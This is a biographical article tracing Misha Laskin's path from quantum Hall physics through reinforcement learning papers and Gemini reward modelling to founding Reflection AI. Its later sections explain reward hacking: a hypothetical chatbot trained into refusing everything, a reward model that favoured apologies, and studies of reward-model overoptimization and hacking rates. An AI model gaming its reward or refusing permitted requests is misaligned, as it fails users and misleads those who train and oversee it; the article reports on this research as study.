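# Misha Laskin: from theoretical physics to reinforcement learning research and Reflection AI

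## From quantum physics and a retail startup to AI, up to 2019

Misha Laskin is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Reflection AI, which he founded in March 2024 with Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on the Go program AlphaGo. Laskin trained as a theoretical physicist, then researched reinforcement learning (RL) at the University of California, Berkeley, and later at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. RL means training a system by letting it act and making rewarded behaviour more likely. Before leaving to start Reflection, Laskin led part of the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models.

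His career matters to the debate about AI agents, which are AI systems that take as many steps as they need in an environment to reach a goal. Most of his research has aimed to make such systems capable and reliable, and in 2024 he bet on large-scale RL on top of language models, an approach every major laboratory now pursues. He also supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Reflection has committed to releasing its weights, and Laskin argues that businesses and governments should own the AI they depend on. People who worry about open weights answer that no developer can recall a model after releasing it.

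The story of Laskin's early years comes mostly from Laskin himself. He told it at length in two interviews, Manifold's podcast *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai* (2025), with the physicist Steve Hsu, and Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* (2024). Sequoia is an investor in Reflection, so it has an interest in how the story sounds. It also published *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a 2026 profile by its editorial director, Kosner. Papers, university records and press reports from the time support much, though not quite all, of the story.

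### Physics

Laskin's family left Russia for Israel when he was one and moved to Washington State when he was nine. They settled in the Tri-Cities, a remote desert area that grew up around the Manhattan Project's plutonium works. He spoke little English, had few friends and got bored with video games. His parents, both chemists, owned the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, and he started reading them. He told Sequoia Capital that Richard Feynman could explain very complicated things to someone without much mathematics. Laskin also liked cases where deep theory had led to something useful, such as the transistor, or satellite navigation, which depends on relativity calculations. He began to think of these as "root node" problems, after the point in a tree diagram from which everything else branches.

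Laskin studied physics and literature at Yale. He chose literature because he had once been a poor reader and had kept reading until he enjoyed it. He then earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago on the fractional quantum Hall effect.

In the ordinary Hall effect, a magnetic field pushes the electrons flowing through a thin conductor sideways, which creates a voltage across it. In the 1980s, Klaus von Klitzing found that at very low temperatures the effect changes in steps rather than smoothly as the field changes, according to Reed College's *Cracking the Quantum Hall Problem*. Other physicists then found steps at fractional values such as one third, where the electrons move together as a kind of liquid. Robert Laughlin shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in physics for his mathematical description of that liquid.

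Can, Laskin and Wiegmann (2014), in *Fractional Quantum Hall Effect in a Curved Space*, took Laughlin's liquid and put it, on paper, on a curved surface such as a dented sphere. The point was not that anyone had a dented sphere of electrons to measure. The way the liquid responds to curvature also determines some of its properties on a flat surface, and these are hard to get at otherwise. Their main result is a formula for the density of electrons at each point:

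ρ = ρ₀ + R/(8π) + (b/(8π)) · l² · ΔR, where b = 1/3 + (ν − 1)/(4ν)

Here ρ₀ is the density on a flat surface, R is the curvature, and l is a small length that depends on the magnetic field's strength. ΔR measures how the curvature at a point differs from the curvature around it. The filling fraction ν is roughly the share of available quantum states that the electrons occupy.

The second term describes how electrons gather where the surface bulges like a ball and thin out where it bends like a saddle. Added up over a whole sphere, this term comes to exactly one extra electron, whatever the size of the sphere. The third term was the hardest to derive because the three physicists needed to know how fluctuations at two points are related as the points merge. That quantity becomes infinite unless one subtracts a piece that depends on the distance between the points. On a curved surface, this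 distance depends on the local shape, so the result does too. Physicists call this the gravitational anomaly because the mathematics of curved space is also that of gravity, though no gravity acts on the electrons here. The size of the correction depends on the liquid, with b equal to 1/3 when ν is 1 and −1/6 when ν is 1/3.

Can and colleagues derived this only for Laughlin's states on surfaces without edges. They expected the result to hold regardless of the details of the forces between the electrons, but did not prove it.

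The M. Laskin who co-wrote the paper is the later AI researcher. Chicago's records list *The Geometry of the Fractional Quantum Hall Effect* (2016) as the thesis of Michael Laskin, with his co-author Paul Wiegmann as advisor. On Manifold, Laskin described the same expansion of the electron density, saying that its first two terms are textbook material and that he had discovered the third during his doctorate. He mentioned it because he had just asked the reasoning models of early 2025 to rederive the expansion, and they had stopped at the second term. Laskin shared the discovery with two co-authors, and their paper credits earlier work with the same formula for the case ν = 1. Their new contribution was to extend it to fractions. The three followed it with a longer treatment, *Geometry of Quantum Hall States* (2014), and physicists have continued to use the work. *Hyperbolic Fractional Chern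 insulators* (2024) cites both papers and a third that Laskin co-wrote in 2016.

### Leaving physics, and Claire

Laskin has explained his departure from physics in two ways. He told Sequoia Capital that one should work on "root node problems of your time", and that physics had been one a hundred years earlier. He told Hsu, more personally, that he had become an expert in a very narrow piece of science, could not picture what it would change even if he succeeded, and did not want to wait decades to find out. The first explanation looks like a lesson he drew later, because he had no other great problem in mind when he left. He says his confidence fell and he went on a "random walk through startup ideas", looking for something practical.

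Laskin ended up at a company named Claire. In autumn 2016, *Startups Face Tough Questions and Jokes at Salesforce’s Pitch Competition* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Claire had won a contest at the annual conference of Salesforce, a business software company. At that stage, Claire's Facebook Messenger chatbot asked consumers what they thought of new or upcoming products. By February 2017 the company was in the winter batch of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and advises young startups, and its pitch had become more ambitious. A brand would send its customers to the chatbot, which would show them products and ask questions about each. Machine learning would then pick out the relevant answers and predict how many of each item to make. Laskin led the technical team, whose members were all theoretical physicists from Chicago.

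Claire's founders said in a description published by Y Combinator (2017) that it was two to five times as accurate at allocating stock as existing methods, but they gave no data. The company's end is harder to date than its beginning. Humantic AI's *Misha Laskin*, a machine-generated career profile and a weak source, lists the company from 2017 to 2019, but 2017 is at least a year too late.

Looking back on Manifold, Laskin said that Claire had turned into a consulting business, with revenue but no real product. He blamed himself, saying that a founder needs deep empathy for the customer, and that he did not understand retailers in that way or much enjoy the work. Essays by Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, make a similar point. Laskin was reading them while he built the company, which he later thought was a bit late.

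### AlphaGo

Laskin says he noticed AlphaGo during his years at Claire. The AlphaGo paper appeared in January 2016, Claire was on stage that October and in Y Combinator the following winter, and Laskin didn't reach an AI laboratory until 2019. The change was therefore more gradual than in Kosner's version, in which a newly qualified physicist reads the paper and abruptly changes the course of his life. Still, Laskin has named AlphaGo as the turning point in every account, and its methods recur in nearly everything he did afterwards.

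Go is a board game for two players on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the DeepMind team first trained a neural network to imitate human experts. The network trained on 30 million positions from games played on an online server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. The previous best was 44 per cent. A network like this is a policy, the part of an RL system that chooses the next action.

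The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the policy played games against earlier versions of itself. Each game ended in a reward, the number that training tries to increase, of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to make the moves it had played in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. Because moves weren't graded individually, a good move in a lost game was also made less likely, but such errors tend to cancel out over very many games. The new policy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one that only imitated people.

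The rules of Go determine who has won, so this is a ground-truth reward. The policy can increase it only by winning.

The team also trained a second network, the value network, to estimate who would win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share an outcome. To avoid this, they generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

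The last component was search. Before each move, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy rated as likely or that had done well in earlier simulations. It evaluated the positions it reached with the value network and with fast games played to the end, then chose the move it had explored most often. The search worked better with the imitation policy than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was stronger. Silver and colleagues supposed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

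In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, in Seoul and won four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to Lee and many spectators but turned out to be very strong. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, so a program that only copied people would hardly ever have chosen it. But Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game four, the one game he won, so rarity alone proves less than accounts of move 37 often suggest.

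Laskin thought move 37 showed that AlphaGo was doing more than brute calculation and had found something creative that people had not thought of. He saw AlphaGo as the first large-scale superhuman agent. He told Sequoia Capital that he went into AI to build agents "from the first day".

But AlphaGo could only play Go, and the language models that later became Laskin's main concern have nearly the opposite strengths. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pre-training, developers train it to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which gives it some competence at almost everything. In post-training, they train it further to behave as they want, such as by answering questions helpfully. The resulting parameters are called weights, and a model whose developer publishes them is called an open-weight model. Laskin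 compares this sequence to AlphaGo's training, which started with imitating people and then used reinforcement learning. The analogy is weakest for the reward, because no set of rules determines whether an essay is good or a complicated task is complete.

### Into Abbeel's laboratory

When Laskin changed fields, language was one branch of AI among several, and after AlphaGo, RL seemed to him the most exciting. He dropped what he was doing and, as he put it on Manifold, "went into a cave" to learn the fundamentals of deep learning and RL.

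Laskin had no credentials in the field, and places in it were already competitive. OpenAI had published a list of "requests for research", problems it wanted outsiders to take up, and around 2018 or 2019 he started working on one. He also cold-emailed many questions to several OpenAI researchers, who answered more graciously than he thought he deserved. He suspects the list was out of date by then and is not sure how much progress he made. But he got to know some of the researchers, and one introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for work on RL and robotics.

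Laskin was also applying to OpenAI's fellows programme, which trained people from other fields. He chose the Berkeley postdoc because he expected to try more ideas there and so learn faster, and because it was not yet obvious that AI would matter most as an industry. Looking back, he thinks either choice would have been fine. Humantic AI dates his start at Berkeley to September 2019. Later, when he was reading applications to the group, he could find no good reason for Abbeel to have taken someone so unproven.

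## Reinforcement learning research at Berkeley and DeepMind, 2019 to 2022

When Laskin arrived at Berkeley, deep RL could train an agent to superhuman level at a single game, but nobody had a clear way to make such agents general. He told Sequoia Capital that the field felt stuck, because if an agent needed six billion steps to learn one task, it was unclear where the data for all the other tasks would come from.

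The problem was worse for agents that learned from images. A researcher can give a simulated robot's policy the exact positions and speeds of its joints, or only a camera image. The image contains much of the same information, yet agents learned far more slowly from it. A policy that starts from raw pixels has to learn to see and to act at the same time, from reward alone. Real robots also can't collect data as fast as simulators, and one well-known grasping project had needed a farm of robotic arms running for months.

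### CURL

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) started from the idea that if pixels contain the positions and speeds, an agent that reads images well enough should learn about as fast from pixels as from those values directly. Laskin and Aravind Srinivas contributed equally to the paper, which came out in April 2020, within Laskin's first year in the field.

Their method gives extra training to the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. In the robot tasks, each observation is a stack of three consecutive frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The program takes two random 84 by 84 pixel crops from each 100 by 100 observation. Each crop uses the same position in all three frames to preserve the robot's movement. Training then adjusts the encoder to produce similar numbers for two crops of the same observation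 and dissimilar numbers for crops of different observations. This extra training doesn't use image labels or the reward.

Call the code of one crop q, the code of its partner k₊, and the codes of crops from other observations k₁, k₂ and so on. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ]

where qᵀWk is a single number for how similar two codes are, and W is a grid of weights that the network learns along with the encoder. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying code minimises the version above.)

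Suppose that q scores 2 with its partner and 1 and 0 with crops of two other observations. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the partner's share of the total is 7.39/11.11, or 67 per cent, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the partner's score to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, its share rises to 94 per cent and the loss falls to 0.07. An encoder that scored all three equally would have a loss of 1.10. In the robot experiments each crop had 511 wrong partners instead of two, which makes the matching much harder.

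An ordinary RL algorithm trains on the same crops at the same time, and both objectives update the encoder, with equal weight in nearly all the experiments.

Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots and mechanical puzzles, and on 26 Atari video games. After 100,000 steps on six control tasks, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading method that learns a model of its surroundings and trains on experience the model simulates. After 500,000 steps, CURL matched the median score of an agent that received joint positions and speeds directly, which no image-based method had done before.

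CURL's Atari result was weaker than the headline suggests. After about two hours of play, its median score was 17.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 100. SimPLe, a method that learns a model of the game, had a lower median of 14.4 but a higher mean, 44.3 to CURL's 38.1. CURL beat the human score in two games but lost nearly every point in Pong.

CURL cropped the images for the RL algorithm as well as for the matching task. When Srinivas and colleagues cropped them for the matching task only, scores on the control tasks still averaged about twice those of the plain pixel agent. Scores on most tasks were higher when the RL algorithm also received cropped images, so some of CURL's gains came from the cropping itself.

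### How much the cropping did

That same month, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, removed the matching task. Laskin is listed first and shares equal credit with Kimin Lee. Their method, RAD, leaves the RL algorithm unchanged and alters only the images it trains on. This practice, called data augmentation, was already routine in image recognition. They tried ten alterations, including cropping, rotation, colour changes and blacking out small patches.

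These are their mean scores, out of about 1,000, on the six control tasks after 100,000 steps. The plain agent in the first and last columns is Soft Actor-Critic, a standard RL algorithm that CURL and RAD also used here.

| Task | Plain agent, pixels | CURL | RAD | Plain agent, joint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a finger | 224 | 767 | 856 | 811 |
| Swing up a pole | 200 | 582 | 828 | 835 |
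| Reach a target | 136 | 538 | 826 | 746 |
| Run (cheetah) | 130 | 299 | 447 | 616 |
| Walk (two legs) | 127 | 403 | 504 | 891 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 97 | 769 | 840 | 746 |

RAD outscored CURL on every task, so on these benchmarks an agent could do without the matching objective. It is harder to tell how much the objective hurts, because on five of the six tasks RAD didn't crop the image but moved all of it around inside a slightly larger frame, which often worked better. Both methods cropped only on the walking task, where RAD's runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 191) that its lead means little.

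Laskin and colleagues thought RAD did better than CURL because it trained only for the reward, which is also what the benchmark measures. They still defended CURL for cases where rewards are rare or absent, since its encoder can learn without them. Their argument seems reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it.

They also worked out why cropping helps. A crop hides the edges of the picture and shifts the rest. Shifting alone gave nearly all of the benefit, in some cases with a frame only two pixels larger than the image, while hiding the edges alone did little. The network seems to learn that a robot a few pixels to the left is the same robot. Maps of what the encoder responded to fit this account. Without augmentation, the walker's encoder focused on the forward knee and the cheetah's partly on stars in the background, whereas with cropping the whole outline of the body stood out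 in the maps.

The choice of alteration matters a great deal, though. On BigFish, a game with computer-generated levels, cropping raised the score on unseen levels from 1.9 to 5.4 after training on 100 levels. An agent trained without alterations reached only 4.3 after 200 levels. On StarPilot, a shooting game, randomly distorting the colours cut the score from 18.0 to 7.4. No alteration helped much on Jumper, which requires finding a way through new maps.

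Ilya Kostrikov, Denis Yarats and Rob Fergus independently reached a similar result at about the same time with a method named DrQ. Augmentation remained a research topic for longer than CURL's matching objective. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still used DrQ as a baseline on the same simulated robots. Laskin later endorsed the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that methods which learn from more computation eventually beat those that rely on their designers' own ideas. Augmentation is somewhat at odds with that argument, because training a network to ignore small shifts relies on a designer's idea, though a very modest one.

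The agents in the paper were balancing poles, but its statement on wider effects also considered more powerful ones. Laskin and his co-authors wrote that an RL agent will optimise whatever reward someone gives it, and that if the reward is bad for the world, "the more powerful the RL, the worse the outcome". They called for safety research alongside better algorithms and cited existing work on it, but did none in the paper.

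Laskin thinks that coming from physics helped him here. He told Kosner that his "clean slate" let him try things others thought "too obvious to try", and that he was surprised by how hard it was to do a simple thing correctly. In his view, when a simple idea fails, it is often because people haven't tried hard enough. CURL is a fair example, since the paper reports that an efficient implementation of random cropping was extremely important to the method's success.

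### Decision Transformer

According to Kosner, Laskin's most cited Berkeley paper is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021), in which he had a smaller part. He is listed sixth of nine authors. Lili Chen and Kevin Lu contributed equally as first authors, and Abbeel was again a co-author.

The paper deals with offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and can't try actions itself. The usual approach trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, then favours actions with high estimates. Because the agent can't test these estimates, it tends to settle on actions whose value the network has overestimated. Chen and colleagues avoided estimating value. They treated behaviour as a sequence and used a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to continue it.

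Each moment in a recording becomes three items: the total reward still to come (the "return-to-go"), the state, and the action. A recording reads R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂ and so on. The transformer learns to predict each action from the items before it. A user then enters a desired return and the starting state, and the transformer supplies an action. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return.

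One of the paper's illustrations is finding the shortest path through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for each step away from the goal. A small version has four points, A, B, C and the goal, and two recorded walks:

- A to B to goal, recorded as (−2, A, go to B), (−1, B, go to goal)
- A to C to B to goal, recorded as (−3, A, go to C), (−2, C, go to B), (−1, B, go to goal)

If the target at A is −2, the matching action is to go to B. That step has a reward of −1, so the target becomes −2 − (−1) = −1, and the matching action at B is to go to the goal. If the target at A is −3, the transformer takes the detour. It has learned to do the task both well and badly, and the target determines which it does. In the experiments, the requested and achieved scores were closely related on every task.

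In tests on four Atari games using only 1 per cent of a standard set of recordings, Decision Transformer outscored Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the strongest conventional method in the comparison, on Breakout and Seaquest. It scored slightly lower than CQL on Pong and far lower on Qbert, with 15 to CQL's 104 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On nine data sets of simulated running and hopping, it averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9. In a puzzle where the agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward in a later one, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent after training on 10,000 random attempts.

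Imitating only the successful attempts did as well as Decision Transformer on the puzzle, at 95.1 per cent. On the robot tasks, copying the best tenth of the data gave almost the same average score as Decision Transformer. The Atari results suggest that the new method does more than copy the best examples. On Breakout, where recordings were scarce, copying the best tenth scored 28.5 and Decision Transformer scored 267.5, apparently because the transformer could also learn from mediocre play.

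Later researchers pointed out that asking for a high return goes wrong when the return depends on luck. For example, an agent might have to choose between a certain 5 points and a 1 in 10 chance of 10 points, with nothing otherwise. Every recording that ended with 10 points contains the gamble, so a transformer asked for 10 will gamble every time and average 1 point. Asking for 5 would work, but whoever sets the target would need to know in advance which returns come from skill. Chen and colleagues suggested conditioning on a whole distribution of returns in settings with chance, but left this for future work.

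The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a chapter to Decision Transformer and identifies a different problem as the method's central limitation. Two recorded attempts may pass through the same point, one after a good beginning and the other before a good ending. Joining those two parts would give a better result than either attempt, but Decision Transformer may not find the combination because no recorded attempt earned such a high return from the start. The chapter covers variants that address this problem, along with versions that learn online or play many games. Five years after the paper, people were still teaching and extending the approach, although it had not replaced conventional RL as Laskin and his coauthors had hoped it might.

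### DeepMind and algorithm distillation

Laskin probably moved to DeepMind around the start of 2022. Kosner writes that Laskin interviewed there in 2021 and spent two and a half years in Abbeel's laboratory, which would run from September 2019 to early 2022. Laskin's listed affiliation was Berkeley on *Decision Transformer* in June 2021 and DeepMind on his next major paper in October 2022. ML Anthology's *Laskin, Michael* also lists work with Abbeel from 2022, but papers often come out after their authors have changed jobs.

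Volodymyr Mnih, who was starting a team in Toronto to work on general agents, interviewed Laskin. Mnih had led the work on DQN, the first deep RL agent to learn Atari games from raw pixels, and Laskin's future co-founder Antonoglou was one of his co-authors. Mnih seems to have shared Laskin's taste in research. He told Kosner that Laskin liked to start with very simple approaches, had "a knack for finding the simplest approach that will work on a problem", and produced results within weeks. Mnih was a friendly colleague speaking for an investor's profile, but Laskin's papers support what he said about simplicity.

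Their main paper together, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), began as a hackathon project. It addresses a limitation of Decision Transformer and its successors. Those systems learn a policy from recordings, but the policy doesn't improve with practice, so if it fails at a new task, it keeps failing until someone retrains it. Laskin and Luyu Wang contributed equally, and Mnih is the last of the 14 authors.

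Their explanation was that the earlier systems had never seen learning happen. Either the recordings came from agents that were already skilled, or the transformer looked at too short a stretch to notice any improvement. Algorithm distillation changes the recordings in three steps:

1. Run an ordinary RL algorithm separately on many tasks, and save everything each agent does, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
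2. Train a transformer to predict the next action in these histories, from a context long enough to cover several attempts.
3. Freeze the transformer's weights and put it in a new task, where its own attempts and rewards gradually fill the context.

In a learning history, each attempt is usually a bit better than the ones before it. To predict the next attempt accurately, the transformer must capture how the agent is improving as well as what it is currently doing. Given its own poor attempts as context, the transformer should then produce a slightly better one, which becomes part of the context for the next attempt.

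Most of the tests took place in small dark rooms. In the simplest, the agent knew its position on a 9 by 9 grid and had 20 steps to find a goal it couldn't see and could recognize only by the reward it received there. A harder version hid a key and a door, which made 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. Another test used a three-dimensional maze that the agent saw as images.

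The transformer improved with practice in all of them. In the dark rooms it matched RL², a method that learns to adapt by practising directly in the environment, and in the maze it came within 13 per cent. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer on expert behaviour alone, it mostly failed to explore or learn. This is the most informative comparison in the paper, because the only difference was whether the recordings showed learning. Improvement first appeared when the context was long enough to hold about one attempt, and became nearly optimal with two to four.

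Mnih was most excited that the transformer learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated. This was partly because the original algorithm ran up to 100 copies of an agent in parallel, all learning from one another, while each saved history followed only one copy. The transformer therefore imitated an agent that seemed to learn very quickly by itself. But the team also tried an algorithm with a single agent and kept only every tenth attempt, which made the recorded progress look faster than it was, and the transformer again learned faster than the original. The original still ended up slightly better on each task, and the step count excludes the thousands of training runs that supplied the histories.

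"New task" also has a narrow meaning here, generally a new goal in a familiar kind of room. The biggest change was in a game of choosing among ten levers, where the odd-numbered levers were usually the good ones in training and the even-numbered ones were in the test. The transformer adapted to the switch and RL² did not, but this is a much smaller change than an unfamiliar game would be.

The team stressed task length as a limitation. Attempts in these tests lasted 20 to 50 steps, whereas most interesting tasks take far longer, and the computation a transformer needs rises with the square of its context length. Laskin had expected long contexts to need a research breakthrough, but he told Sequoia Capital that by 2024 more computing power and scale had largely removed that obstacle for language models. Mnih now describes the paper as an early example of self-improvement within a model's context,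 which he says has become a very active area of language-model research.

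## Gemini reward models and the founding of Reflection AI, 2023 to mid-2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the algorithm distillation paper, and it changed what Laskin and his future co-founder, Ioannis Antonoglou, worked on. Early in 2023, Kosner writes, Google's chief executive declared a "code red", and a few months later the company merged its Google Brain laboratory into DeepMind. Google put Antonoglou in charge of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for Gemini. RLHF trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Laskin wanted to join the Gemini team, and Antonoglou asked him to lead the work on reward models, which predict how good an answer is.

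RLHF had been a crucial part of ChatGPT's training, so RL now had a mass-market use. ChatGPT could also answer questions on almost anything, the kind of generality Laskin had been trying to reach through RL. He told Kosner that his field had been looking at general agents "completely the wrong way" because it assumed generality was still unsolved. In his 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, he described the internet as an enormous collection of tasks, in which Wikipedia, for example, is the task of describing historical events and Stack Overflow is the task of answering programming questions.

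### Two jobs on Gemini

Antonoglou had joined DeepMind in 2012 as its 25th employee. He wrote a clean version of the DQN code for other researchers to build on, then made AlphaGo's neural networks run fast enough, first on graphics chips and later on Google's unreliable first AI processors. He was in Seoul for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Afterwards he worked on successors that needed less and less human input. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, AlphaZero added chess and shogi, and MuZero learned without being given the rules, by building a model of how its actions changed the game.

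*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the models, only partly supports the account of the two men's roles. Its contributor list names Antonoglou as co-lead for "RL Techniques" with Julian Schrittwieser. "Michael Laskin" appears among several hundred core contributors with no role beside his name, and the list has no heading for reward models. The evidence that he led that work is therefore his own statement and Sequoia's, though nothing in the report contradicts it. The show notes to The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025) credit him with leading RLHF as a whole, which conflicts with his own account. Kosner's figure of "two years" for the pair's joint work on Gemini 1 and 1.5 also looks too long, since they left in March 2024.

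### How RLHF works

The *Gemini* report describes the process in four steps:

1. Collect prompts that resemble what real users ask.
2. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on good answers to such prompts, written by human experts or by a model.
3. Generate several answers to each prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model on their choices.
4. Run RL. The language model, now the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

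People compare answers in the third step because, for many capabilities, it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for each answer. The standard way assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

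Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P for the choices people made. If the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. When the person chose B, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to its other scores.

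In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy's answers drift from those of the model it started as. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows a frozen copy of the starting model being used to calculate this penalty. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Developers add the penalty because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become less reliable for answers that differ more from those.

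Google also kept retraining the reward model. The *Gemini* report describes a loop in which RL tests the limits of the reward model while new human data improves it.

### The chatbot that never answers

Reward hacking means that a policy scores well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Laskin gave Sequoia Capital an example. A developer notices a chatbot discussing topics it shouldn't, and adds training data in which the chatbot politely declines. The new examples all show correct refusals, and none shows the chatbot properly answering a sensitive question. The reward model can then learn to give any refusal a high score. Sooner or later, training against that reward leads the policy to refuse more broadly, and the chatbot can end up never answering anything.

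Laskin's example was hypothetical, but *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a similar case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Laskin suspected that similar faults explained much of what users complained about at the time, such as chatbots refusing more often or leaning politically one way. He said the fault starts in the data and the reward model amplifies it. He offered no evidence from inside Google for this.

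When a reward model is faulty, a better RL algorithm mostly finds the faults sooner. Laskin compared this to a chess player who judges every position badly and so gains nothing by planning ten moves ahead. AlphaGo did not have this problem because it had a ground-truth reward.

### The paper Laskin calls underrated

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper, addresses what Laskin calls the "fundamental problem of post-training". Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how far a policy can raise its score from a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model chose between pairs of answers, and they used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.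 They then optimized the policy using only the proxy's scores and could check the gold score at any time.

They optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was ordinary RL. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy as it is, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

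- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it held when they used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

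Laskin summarized the paper as showing the effect at all scales and for every algorithm tried. This is accurate, but the paper covered only two algorithms, and he didn't mention that larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak. More preference data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

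The design also doesn't account for people sometimes preferring an answer that only looks right, because the gold model is correct by definition. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advised caution in extending their curves to more capable systems.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in some newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. The RL formula still fit well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that with such methods the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once.

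In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much additional preference data can help. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so in the simplest form of their formula the gain rises by only about 41 per cent. They also proved an upper limit of this form in a simplified model, where no better method of fitting the reward model could exceed it.

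Larger models hack rewards less often, but they still do it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested models on images as well as text, reported a reward-hacking rate of 11.9 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model, even with the better reward design and clean data.

### Breadth, depth and a missing check

Laskin and Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in March 2024. The idea came out of their work on Gemini. Laskin told Sequoia Capital that nothing in the post-training recipe was specific to chat. They had collected chat data and got a good chatbot, and he thought the same approach would produce other abilities with data for those abilities.

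Laskin described what AI systems lacked in terms of breadth, meaning how many kinds of task a system can handle, and depth, meaning how complex a task it can complete reliably. AlphaGo was perhaps the deepest agent anyone had built, but it couldn't play noughts and crosses. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT had breadth but little depth. The internet holds few records of someone working through a long task one step at a time. In his view, RL would add depth to the breadth of language models.

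Depth is hard to reach because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 95 per cent per step the chance is below 1 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 90 per cent. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that any mistake is fatal. An agent that notices and fixes its errors can do much better, so learning to recover may matter as much as making fewer errors.

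In mid-2024, most people built agents by writing elaborate prompts around a language model. The best coding agents of this kind solved roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. Laskin thought this approach would not go much further, because the people writing the prompts were doing the agent's thinking for it. But he valued it as a starting point for RL, which can only reinforce success that sometimes happens. An agent can learn from succeeding 13 per cent of the time, but not from always failing.

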